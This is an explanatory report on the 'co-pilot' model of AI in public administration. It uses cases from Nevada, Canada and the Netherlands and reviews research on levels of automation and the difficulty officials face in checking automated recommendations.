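# The AI co-pilot model in public administration and the research on levels of automation

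## What does it mean for AI to act as a co-pilot in a public office?

In the co-pilot model of public administration, an AI system analyses a person's case and advises on it, while a public official makes the decision and answers for it. Agencies in Singapore, Canada and the United States describe their use of AI in roughly these terms. This division of labour predates AI, and engineers and psychologists have studied how people work alongside automatic systems since the mid-twentieth century, mostly in cockpits and industrial control rooms. They have learned a good deal about how checking a machine affects the person who does it.

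In Nevada, for example, a worker who is refused unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing by video and rules on the case. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), software from Google then compares the hearing transcript with related cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision for the referee to verify. The referee can sign the decision or revise it and send it for further investigation, according to the technology site Notebookcheck.

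In this report, an *officer* is any public official who makes or signs a decision about a person's case, including referees, caseworkers, benefits assessors, visa officers and judges. A *recommendation* is an AI output that proposes a decision. A risk score or a summary of the file is not a recommendation, because it informs the officer without proposing what to do. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation. It is correct if the recommendation was wrong and mistaken if the recommendation was right. *Discretion* is the freedom that the law and the organisation leave an officer to judge the individual case, for example to find that someone who quit a job to nurse a dying parent had good reason to leave.

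Nevada's figures show how much depends on referees knowing when to override the software. The contract with Google required a 90 per cent success rate, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a report that the Associated Press carried in March 2026. Software that only just met that standard would get ten appeals in a hundred wrong, and referees would have to find and override those ten without mistakenly overriding any of the other ninety. Officials expect the software to produce a ruling in five minutes and the referee's review to add ten to thirty, compared with ten minutes to several hours for the process without AI. The simplest appeals may therefore take longer than before. Any time saved would come from complicated appeals, where half an hour of checking replaces hours of a referee's own work.

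Nevada's employment department (DETR) gives a more favourable account in its award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), which says the tool cut decision times by up to 75 per cent. Yet in March 2026 the department was still testing it on old appeals and had not begun the planned rollout, so that figure can hardly describe everyday use. In the tests, the software sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the appeal documents, though the department's director said both faults were gone.

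Officials often say that a referee in this position is "in the loop". The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission in 2020, provides convenient definitions. With a human in the loop, the AI only provides recommendations or other input, and nothing happens until a person acts. With a human on the loop (the commission prefers "over"), the system runs by itself while a person supervises and can take control when something unexpected happens. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can override it. The commission advises organisations to consider the severity and probability of harm when choosing between these arrangements. It also says that the AI has to give a human in the loop enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors it used and their weights. A mandatory signature puts a referee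 in the loop by definition, even if the referee signs without looking.

### The model and its name

Sellen and Horvitz (2024), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, gave the model its main statement. Both work at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants under the name Copilot, and they write about AI in general, with government nowhere in particular view. On their account the metaphor implies a partner with five features:

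- It operates under human direction and oversight.
- It communicates fluently, in conversation.
- It has some degree of agency in working toward shared goals.
- Its scope is broad, but it also has well-defined skills that supplement the pilot's.
- It can act as a backup, helping to monitor the situation and taking over tasks when needed.

Human direction matters most to Sellen and Horvitz. The pilot makes the critical decisions, gives the co-pilot tasks and takes them back, and bears ultimate responsibility for the flight. They concede that human oversight may not improve outcomes and that machines may be more accurate at some predictive and diagnostic tasks. They still favor a clear hierarchy because it makes explicit who is accountable and who must ensure that someone has weighed the best evidence and the consequences.

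The term "co-pilot" covers both a claim about responsibility, that an identifiable person decides, and a claim about quality, that this person will notice when the machine is wrong. An agency can establish responsibility by requiring a signature, but whether the signer will notice the machine's errors is an empirical question that no rule about who signs can settle.

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, writes in *A co-pilot, not a replacement* (2025) that AI "should serve as a co-pilot, not an autopilot". Its use of the metaphor is not entirely consistent, because it also says that a co-pilot works "much like autopilot in aviation", with the system managing routine operations and the human making the critical decisions. GovTech places the co-pilot between assistance, where AI only makes suggestions, and full automation, where it executes tasks independently. It sensibly adds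 that the benefits appear only when people verify the output and put the time they save to better use.

Others reserve the word for systems that only make suggestions. *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?* (Weiser, 1992) describes a computer co-pilot that watches the aircraft and the situation, offers advice and answers questions. An officer's job is considerably different when software issues the approval letter in routine cases than when it proposes an approval and waits. Engineers have long graded such differences on a ten-level scale. Here "co-pilot" has the narrower sense of a system that advises the officer, who makes the decision.

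That sense may become harder to keep as agencies adopt AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task by themselves. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, issued in 2026 by IMDA, Singapore's infocommunications and media authority, states that humans remain accountable, but also that continuous oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale".

### Why agencies choose it

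Most official explanations for keeping a human in charge start with accountability. A decision about someone's income or right to stay in a country needs a person who can explain it and whom a court can hold to that explanation. Laws in some places also restrict fully automated decisions. Agencies also cite the need for individual judgment. In the foreword to the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that Canada's immigration department (IRCC) released in February 2026, the deputy minister writes that AI "lacks nuanced understanding and ethical judgment".

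Agencies also adopt these tools to manage their workload. Nevada sought software because it had too many appeals and too few referees. IRCC cites growing volumes of applications, backlogs and tighter resources, and says its automation has assessed more than seven million applications. The pressure to clear a backlog quickly is in tension with the motives of accountability and individual judgment, which call for careful officers. State senator Skip Daly, a critic of the Nevada project, doubted that the tool would save much time if humans still had to review its work. He also expected the reviewers to change, saying, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

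Canada has tried to limit the danger by restricting what the software may propose. IRCC's tools may flag straightforward, low-risk files for a faster decision, but they "do not refuse or recommend refusing any applications", so no officer starts from a recommendation to refuse. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported that Nevada's software, by contrast, may recommend approving, denying or modifying a claim. Canadian officers might still come to treat the absence of a flag as a bad sign, although IRCC expects them to approve most of the files its tool does not flag.

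The Canadian example also shows that "the officer decides" can be accurate but incomplete. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool for visitor records, the documents that let visitors extend their stay. In the most routine cases, the tool itself approves eligibility, and an officer then does the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. In *Drawing the Line*, Canadian immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo (2026) objects that the department treats its systems as operational support because an officer makes the final decision, and therefore does not subject them to the transparency and legislative scrutiny that a decision-making system would attract.

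The value of an officer's final say depends on how much discretion the officer has. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that welfare workers, police officers and other "street-level bureaucrats" in effect make public policy, because they deal with citizens directly, have too little time and money, and must choose how to apply general rules to particular people. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers reduced that power in the Dutch student grants office. Its officials once knew their students and telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary. A department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education, and a girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data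 and print decisions. By the early 1980s, officers could only accept or reject what the computer proposed. They were still formally responsible for every application, but in practice they pressed a button. In 1986 a new law removed that step, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officers.

This was in effect a co-pilot arrangement, some forty years before the slogan, and it did not last. One agency is weak evidence for a general law, and Bovens and Zouridis expect the change mainly in large, centralised agencies whose rules have an if/then form. They expect it much less where the law lists interests for an officer to weigh. They call the intermediate stage a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officers work through software that structures the case. In a system-level bureaucracy the software decides, and discretion passes to the people who design it. Dutch child benefit had reached this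 stage by 2014. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77 per cent of the decisions that year, while civil servants took the cases with a possible fraud risk or with foreign elements and missing data.

One advantage of the shift is that software does not judge applicants on informal observations, such as whether they came by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in similar agencies that found much better legal quality in decisions made with full expert-system support. The disadvantage is less flexibility. A frontline official can soften a rule for one person, but a rule in code stays the same until someone redesigns the system. Dedyaev (2026) draws this contrast in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*. Agencies that adopt the co-pilot model hope to gain the consistency of software while keeping the official involved.

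### How far the cockpit comparison holds

The human co-pilot of an airliner, called the first officer, is a licensed pilot who sits at a second set of controls and can land the aircraft if the captain collapses. On each flight, one pilot flies and the other monitors. *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), treats monitoring as a job with its own duties. The FAA had begun to favour the term "pilot monitoring" over "pilot not flying" in 2003 because, according to an FAA training recommendation, it is better to describe pilots by what they are doing.

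In a public office these jobs are reversed, with the software assembling the analysis and drafting the decision while the officer watches for errors. The officer is responsible for the outcome, as a captain is, but does the work of a monitoring pilot. The co-pilot model also does not allow the software to take over if the officer falters, as a first officer could. Monitoring is hard even for licensed professionals whose own lives are at stake. The FAA recommendation cites three fatal crashes, Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214, as examples of crews that failed to notice and respond to a critical event in the aircraft's flight path. It partly blames airlines' weak monitoring procedures and poor training.

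Aviation offers one argument for this reversal, in which the senior partner watches while the junior one does the handling. According to a report that the Flight Safety Foundation summarised, status can stop a junior pilot from voicing concerns, and having the captain at the controls seems to get in the way of effective command. But a captain who monitors also flies regularly and can judge the first officer's work against their own recent practice. A public official who has stopped drafting decisions gradually loses that basis for comparison, a difficulty that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described for industrial operators in 1983. Sellen and Horvitz suggest that designers consider where AI should monitor people instead, as a spellchecker does. An official who reached a decision and then received a machine's objections would be closer to a real captain with a real co-pilot.

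Mark Weiser, who ran the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California, argued against using computers as co-pilots. He did so in October 1992 at an event on "interface agents", the software assistants of the day. Litt (2025) revisits the talk in *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs*. Weiser asked how a computer should help a pilot avoid a collision. An assistant would call out a warning and tell the pilot to go right and down. Weiser preferred a cockpit that keeps the pilot aware of the surrounding airspace at all times, so that flying into another aircraft would be as unlikely as walking into a wall. Litt's modern equivalent is the head-up display, or HUD, which projects altitude and horizon onto a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight.

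A referee's version of that display would organize the evidence without proposing a ruling. It might put the employer's dates beside the worker's, and each part of the legal test beside the evidence that bears on it. The referee would see the case more clearly but would still have to decide it.

Weiser admits in his slides that an agent is the better model for some things, such as filtering information, and that his alternative is harder to build because it requires rethinking the whole system. Hearing records pose a further problem because a referee can't take in two hours of testimony at a glance, as a pilot can the positions of nearby aircraft. A display that condenses the testimony has already selected what the referee will see. The referee would also still have to write the ruling, which is the work that Nevada wanted to shorten.

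Litt would use both displays and assistants. He would delegate routine, predictable work to an assistant and give experts better instruments for unusual cases, as a pilot leaves level flight to the autopilot but takes the controls after a bird strike. He and Weiser both argue from examples rather than experiments. Litt's rule of thumb is also harder to apply in an office than in the air, because a bird strike is obvious, while an appeal in which the software has missed a document can look entirely routine.

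## Where does an AI adviser sit on the levels of automation?

Sheridan and Verplank drew up the ten-level scale for remote-controlled underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Steering every movement of a mechanical arm by hand was tedious and error-prone, but nobody could yet build a robot that did the work alone. The scale described the arrangements between full manual control and full automation. The table paraphrases the shortened version that Sheridan and two colleagues published in 2000.

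| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Carries it out, and tells the person only if asked |
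| 9 | Carries it out, and itself determines whether to tell the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

An AI adviser could sit anywhere from level 2 to level 5, since a person still has to act before any suggestion takes effect. At level 6, the suggestion takes effect unless the person stops it, though an agency could still accurately say that its officers can overrule the software.

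Deciding a claim takes many steps, however, and Sheridan and Verplank meant their scale to describe only one. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the title of the original table restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied the scale to whole jobs, where a single number can leave out most of what the software does.

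### Four stages of a claim

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A *stage of automation* is the part of the work that a machine takes on, and the *level of automation* is how much of that stage the machine does without the human. One system can work at a different level in each stage.

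Suppose a hotel cleaner with irregular hours claims help with the rent. The claim would pass through the stages like this:

1. Gathering information. At a low level, an officer asks the cleaner for payslips and a tenancy agreement. At a high level, software fetches earnings from the tax authority and determines which documents go into the file.
2. Analysing it. The software works out an average monthly income and compares the rent on the claim with the rent the landlord declared.
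3. Choosing an action. The possibilities are a full award, a reduced award, a refusal or a request for more evidence. The software might list all of them or propose one.
4. Carrying it out. Someone, or something, sends the letter and starts the payments.

Now suppose the agency pays the full award to anyone whose regular income is below £1,000 a month. The cleaner earned £900, £900 and £1,500 in the last three months, but £600 of the £1,500 was back pay from the year before. The software averages the three figures, gets £1,100 and proposes a reduced award. An officer who compares the proposal with the rule will find nothing wrong, because the software has applied the rule correctly to the wrong income. To catch the mistake, the officer has to check the earnings records and redo part of the analysis.

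In these terms, a recommendation comes from the third stage and a risk score from the second. Nevada's software automates much of both stages, even though a referee signs the result. The display Weiser and Litt prefer would automate the gathering of information and some of the analysis, but not the choice. The cleaner's case suggests this would remove only some of the danger. An officer who saw "average income: £1,100" on a well-designed screen, with no recommendation, could easily make the same wrong decision.

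Parasuraman and colleagues would evaluate such a design in two rounds. The first round covers its effects on human performance. In a benefits office, that means finding out whether the tool lightens the officers' workload, whether they still understand each case, whether they check less than they should and whether their skills fade. The second covers the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors, such as how often the software miscalculates an income and what happens to a tenant who loses an award by mistake. Designers may then use the results to choose a different level of automation for one of the stages.

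Agencies tend to talk about reliability first. The 90 per cent success rate in Nevada's contract with Google is for the second round, and it does not measure how well referees work with the software. A tool could meet that target and still leave referees worse at spotting the remaining errors than they were without it.

### What "the AI only advises" can mean

An agency could describe any of the following designs by saying that the AI advises and the officer has the final say.

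| Design | Level on the 1978 scale | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The software ranks several possible decisions | 2 or 3 | No decision |
| The software proposes one decision, and the officer writes and issues it | 4 | No decision |
| The software proposes one decision and issues it on approval | 5 | No decision |
| The software proposes one decision and issues it unless vetoed | 6 | The proposal takes effect |

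With a ranked list, the officer on the cleaner's case has to compare a reduced award with a full one, and might wonder why the full award is listed. The order of the list can still influence the choice. *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance* (Van Rooy, 2024) gives the example of a policymaker who receives several plans for a piece of land and leans toward whichever comes first. With a single proposal, the officer has nothing to compare it with and has to think of alternatives unaided.

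When the software issues a decision on approval, agreeing can take less work than overriding. An officer can agree in a second, with one click that sends the letter, but may have to recalculate the award and write a new letter to override the software. An agency can narrow this gap, for instance by having the software draft the alternative letter too, but the term "on approval" doesn't imply that it will.

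A veto works only if the officer gets to the file in time. If an officer receives 60 proposals a day and has time to open 40, the software decides the other 20. At the sixth level of the original scale, which Johnson and colleagues reproduce, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the later, shortened version gives the human a restricted time to veto.

Software can also determine which cases an officer sees. Suppose an agency renews 10,000 housing awards a month, and its software sends 500 of them to officers and renews the rest. Even if the officers decide those 500 freely, with no recommendation from the software, the software has decided the other 9,500 at level 7 or higher. If 2 per cent of those renewals are wrong, there are 190 errors that no officer can override, because no officer opens the files.

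The agency might answer that its staff never had time to check 10,000 renewals, and that most went through unexamined before the software was introduced. If so, the software has not reduced the amount of checking, but it now chooses whom to check. That matters a great deal to a tenant who is investigated every year while the neighbours never are. Johnson and colleagues raise a similar point about the scale itself. Fetching options seems a lesser task than choosing among them, but if the computer filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they were, it is hard to say who holds the power.

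### Newer scales for public offices and AI agents

Lawyers and public managers need to know who is responsible for a result, which an engineer's scale does not directly tell them. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, therefore built a simpler version for people without technical training. It has five levels of automation:

- The machine offers decisions.
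- It acts with human approval.
- It acts unless a human vetoes.
- It acts and then informs a human.
- It acts without informing anyone.

This scale is easier to use than the ten-level one but less precise. Its lowest level covers software that suggests options for a person to choose from, and the next covers software that picks the best option and carries it out if a person approves. Software that picks one option but leaves the officer to carry it out does not fit neatly into either level.

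Their more original contribution is a separate scale for technical autonomy, meaning how independently the machine performs its task. A system's position on the scale depends on whether a user can trace how it gets from input to output, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether it learns from experience and whether it can draw on new sources of data. For example, two officers might each approve a proposed award with one click. One officer's proposal comes from a fixed formula, so the officer can retrace the calculation and explain it to the claimant. The other's comes from a model that keeps learning from new cases, so that officer may be unable to explain it, and the same claim might have produced a different proposal a month earlier.

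Simmler and Frischknecht arrange these properties in successive levels, so that a system becomes opaque, then unpredictable, then able to learn, and finally open to outside data. Real systems need not acquire them in that order. A language model that words its answers differently each time and searches the internet, but learns nothing from the cases it handles, is open without being adaptable and so fits none of the levels. The researchers also acknowledge that their taxonomy cannot determine whether a task is suitable for automation.

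Van Rooy applies the five levels of automation to government and pairs them with common biases in human judgment. Where the machine only offers options, for example, officials may favour the one that fits their existing beliefs or resembles a recent success. Van Rooy suggests showing them diverse options and explaining how each serves the policy's goals. The pairings are plausible, but they come from invented examples, and Van Rooy did not measure whether a bias is stronger at one level than another.

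Researchers have proposed several new scales for AI agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user:

| Level | The user's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand while the user plans and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
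| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or needs consent for a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone; the user can only watch or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues place the "copilot" at level 1 and recommend that level for high-stakes work that requires expertise and carries legal consequences. A benefits decision fits that description well. Nevada's referee is harder to place. Nothing takes effect without the referee, as at level 1, but checking the software's proposed ruling is more like the work of a level 4 approver. Still, a level 4 agent contacts its user only occasionally, while a referee reviews every appeal. Feng and colleagues recommend level 4 for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions, and warn that disengaged users may approve actions carelessly. An agency with a backlog is likely to want the time savings of level 4 even for work that fits the level 1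 recommendation.

They also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still stop and ask before each step. To measure autonomy, they would run an agent without help, then add human involvement until it succeeds often enough. This test does not fully separate autonomy from capability, since an incompetent agent that fails alone could receive the same level as a capable one built to wait for a person.

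In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) grade what an AI agent can do and what it is allowed to do on separate scales. They work at ExxonMobil, which uses a review process of this kind to approve AI projects. An agent's capability sets the highest level of autonomy it could have, and the company then chooses a permitted level according to risk, accountability and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. An adviser that takes no action sits at the second of five permitted levels. Zheng and colleagues warn that even such an adviser "can indirectly degrade human decisions".

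Their test of reversibility is awkward to apply to public decisions. They count an agent's change to a software project as reversible, because programmers can restore the earlier version. They count a command to a chemical plant as irreversible. A refusal of housing benefit is reversible in law, since a tribunal can overturn it and order back payments, but if the tribunal takes six months, the tenant may have lost the flat by then.

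None of these scales has become standard. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank and adopts the levels of Feng and colleagues, with stricter governance for higher levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. On one, the AI is a "consultant" when it does substantial work but only if a human calls on it. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. An official who saw only the word "consultant" in a supplier's brochure could therefore misunderstand whether the human or the AI takes the initiative.

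### Do the levels predict anything?

Designers would like to use a scale to predict how a system at a given level will affect the people who use it. Much of the dispute among researchers is about whether they can. David Kaber, a human factors engineer who has worked on such scales, published a critical defence of them in 2018. He accepted that experiments had produced inconsistent results and that researchers relied too much on artificial tasks. He also wrote that the levels would have little importance for design if they could not be connected to how people actually perform. He proposed finer-grained scales and more realistic studies.

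In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the concept is probably at fault. They drew on a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments and ranked the designs in each by how much they automated. Only four of the 18 included participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning compared those four with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full simulator. For each experiment, they looked at the correlation between automation and performance on the main task in routine conditions. A correlation of 1 means that performance always rose with automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

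The correlation was zero in three of the five studies, including the one with nuclear operators. It was 1 in a study of airline pilots and about −0.8 in a study of military personnel who planned routes for drones. With more automation, the nuclear operators had better *situation awareness*, their grasp of what was going on and what was likely to happen next, although researchers commonly expect it to decline.

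These results are a poor basis for predicting how a benefits officer will respond to a new tool. They are also weaker evidence against the levels than they look. The method ranked designs as different only where the difference was statistically significant, so a correlation of zero may mean that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. A correlation of 1 or close to −1 is also fairly easy to get when each study has only a few designs to rank. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method.

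Practitioners have been unimpressed by the levels of automation too. An FAA working group reported that several airlines had started with policies that ranked cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy. But pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, in various combinations, so the airlines dropped the hierarchy and let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

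A public office can mix its tools in the same way. It might fetch documents and issue payments automatically while leaving the analysis and decision to an officer. Unlike the ten-level scale, the four-stage model can describe that arrangement. But Jamieson and Skraaning warn that researchers who add a separate scale for each stage or function may end up describing every system as a unique case, leaving them unable to make general predictions.

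### What the levels leave out

Johnson and colleagues have a different complaint, which is that the shortened list describes only the computer. The original 1978 table had one column for what the human does and another for what the computer does, with arrows between them. They think dropping the human's side encourages designers to ask how independent the computer should be, when they ought to ask what the human and the computer need from each other.

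They would go through the work step by step and list those needs. To approve an action, for example, a person needs the computer's reasoning and its level of confidence, while the computer needs the person's approval and any constraints on what it may do. For the cleaner's claim, the list would show that the officer needs to see the three monthly earnings figures, and that the software needs some way to learn from the officer that one of them includes back pay. A designer who knew only that the system was at "Level 5" would not know either of these things.

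Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to putting human control and computer automation at opposite ends of one line, because that implies that any gain in automation reduces the user's control. Shneiderman gives each its own axis, so that a system can score high on both, and gives the example of surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs. In the benefits office, software could retrieve every record and recalculate the award instantly whenever the officer excluded a payment or changed an assumption. That would be heavily automated, yet the officer would have more control over the result than with a calculator and a pile of payslips. The Dutch student grants officers of the early 1980s, who could only accept or reject the computer's proposal, had heavy automation and very little control.

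The argument shows that some designs can avoid the trade-off, though Shneiderman offers no measure of control that an agency could use to compare two products. He also disagrees with Johnson and colleagues, who want machines to behave more like members of a team. Shneiderman denies that computers are teammates and wants designers to build better instruments for people who remain in charge. The word "co-pilot" fits the team view, while Litt's displays are closer to Shneiderman's instruments.

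Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Kaber argued that the levels are handy for designers, who have to make decisions now, and that researchers should hesitate to discard them until they have something better. He noted that SAE, the car industry's engineering society, has adopted levels of driving automation. Jamieson and Skraaning think this reasoning hinders the search for an alternative. They also note that SAE's scheme excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both help to control the car.

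Kaber's case is stronger for describing a system than for predicting how people will use it. An agency that buys an AI adviser has to specify what the software does at each stage and what happens to a claim if the officer does nothing. The four stages are a convenient way to organise that specification. For the cleaner's claim, the entry for the analysis stage would record that the software calculates the income. The agency could then require the officer to check that figure.

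## Does more automation make its failures harder to handle?

An officer who checks an AI's recommendations must be able to decide cases without it, a skill officers learn mainly by deciding cases. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same difficulty for operators of industrial plants. Engineers often automated a process because they thought people were unreliable, yet they left the operator the tasks they did not know how to automate. These usually included watching the automatic system, noticing when it went wrong and taking over.

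Taking over from an automatic system requires practised skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months watching an automatic system may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also takes over only when something is already wrong, and the job then demands more skill than usual.

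Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process works by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would never have that experience.

Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which is a large part of situation awareness. Operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system must act before building that picture.

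Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge calls checking the computer's decisions an "impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot follow its reasoning and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the company bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

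A computer that only gives advice avoids some of these problems, but not all. Bainbridge argues that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking the problem through. Bainbridge also mentions a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. Senator Daly had a similar doubt about Nevada's software.

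### The lumberjack effect

*Ironies of Automation* presents an argument supported by scattered studies. Testing it requires experiments that compare more and less automated versions of the same system, both when the system works and when it fails. The psychologist Christopher Wickens predicts that the more automated version will do better when it works and worse when it fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is, and researchers call the predicted pattern the lumberjack effect.

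The main evidence that more automation makes failures harder to handle is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, which covered 18 experiments. They ranked the designs in each experiment by *degree of automation*, which rises when a machine does more of a given stage of the work or takes on a later stage. Software that works out a claimant's income and proposes an award therefore ranks above software that only works out the income. The method can't rank a tool that does a great deal of the analysis against one that does a little of the choosing, because nobody knows how to weigh the two against each other. None of the 18 experiments made such a comparison.

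For each experiment, the researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree. Suppose an experiment compares no software, software that calculates income, and software that also recommends a decision, which makes three pairs of designs. If people perform better with the more automated design in every pair, tau is 1, and if they perform worse in every pair, it is −1. If they perform better in two pairs and worse in the third, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3. The calculation also adjusts for ties. The table gives the average tau across experiments for four outcomes.

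| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload, as people rated it themselves | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

The signs of the correlations are what Wickens would predict. With more automation, people tended to perform better in routine conditions, perform worse after a breakdown, have less work and understand the situation less well. But tau measures only the order of the designs, so it can be the same whether a design adds one error per thousand cases or doubles the errors. A tau of .509 therefore does not mean that automation improved performance by half. Each experiment also counts equally, however many people took part.

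The benefit to routine performance is by far the best supported of the four results. More automation worsened performance after a breakdown in five of the nine experiments. Situation awareness fell in five of 11 experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The workload result is weaker than it looks, because the published t statistic of −1.284 from 12 experiments corresponds to a p-value of about .11, not .056.

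"Breakdown" here means only that the automation stopped working altogether and people had to do the task by hand. The researchers' situation awareness category includes cases in which people followed wrong advice, as well as tests with direct questions about the state of the task. The last row of the table is therefore the most relevant to an agency that wants to know what officers do with a wrong recommendation, and the evidence there is mixed.

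### From analysis to recommendation

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for the point at which automation starts to do harm, and found it between the second and third of the four stages. Failures did relatively little damage when the machine only gathered and analysed information, but much more when it also helped to choose the action. In the six experiments that compared designs on either side of this boundary, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown.

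Their explanation is that choosing an action forces people to think about the situation. Psychologists have long known that people remember things better when they produce them themselves (the generation effect). An officer who has to propose an award for the hotel cleaner must at least consider what the cleaner regularly earns, but can skip that step when given a proposed award.

By definition, a tool that recommends a decision lies on the riskier side of the boundary. This boundary is probably the meta-analysis's most useful finding for anyone designing a co-pilot, but there is very little evidence for it. Only two of the six experiments supplied data on performance after a breakdown, so the figure of −.90 is the average of two numbers. The researchers also found the boundary after seeing the results, while looking for factors that might explain the differences between experiments.

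Two experiments that Wickens describes come closer to the problem of bad advice. In one of them, which was among the 18, people at the University of Michigan steered a simulated robotic arm. Some steered unaided, some steered along an orange line on the screen, and some used an autopilot that followed the line. After the participants had practised for several hours and completed six successful trials, the researchers entered the wrong coordinates, so that the line led the arm into a table. The autopilot group, which had performed best in the earlier trials, did worst in this one. The line had helped the people who steered along it in the routine trials, and their performance suffered very little when it was wrong.

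That result favours software that analyses a case without recommending a decision. The comparison with a benefits office is imperfect, though, because people who steered the arm could see it heading for the table, while an officer gets no such warning when an income has been calculated wrongly.

The other experiment, by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore, involved 48 people with experience of air traffic control. Software advised them on how to keep aircraft apart, and they could accept or reject its advice. The advice was correct for several blocks of trials, but then the software recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft too close to a third one. The controllers handled this first failure much worse than conflicts where the advice had been correct. Half of them had an extra display that showed the aircraft's altitudes, and this group's performance fell much less. The group also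 knew more about the airspace when the researchers questioned them, which suggests that poor situation awareness explained at least part of the problem.

Trapsilawati's experiment is the nearest parallel to an officer with a wrong recommendation, since nothing broke and the advice looked normal. However, it did not test the boundary between analysing and recommending, because it had no condition in which software that only analysed the traffic made a mistake. Wickens acknowledges that the full comparison has not yet been done.

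### The dispute over expert operators

Critics doubt that experts in realistic work would behave like the students in most of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, examined this with the nuclear operators whose situation awareness improved with automation. Eight crews tested a simulated plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with a computerised procedure at three degrees of automation. During the test, one relief valve stuck open. The software could not continue, and the crew had to find the valve and deal with it. Greater automation did not make the crews significantly slower or less successful, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

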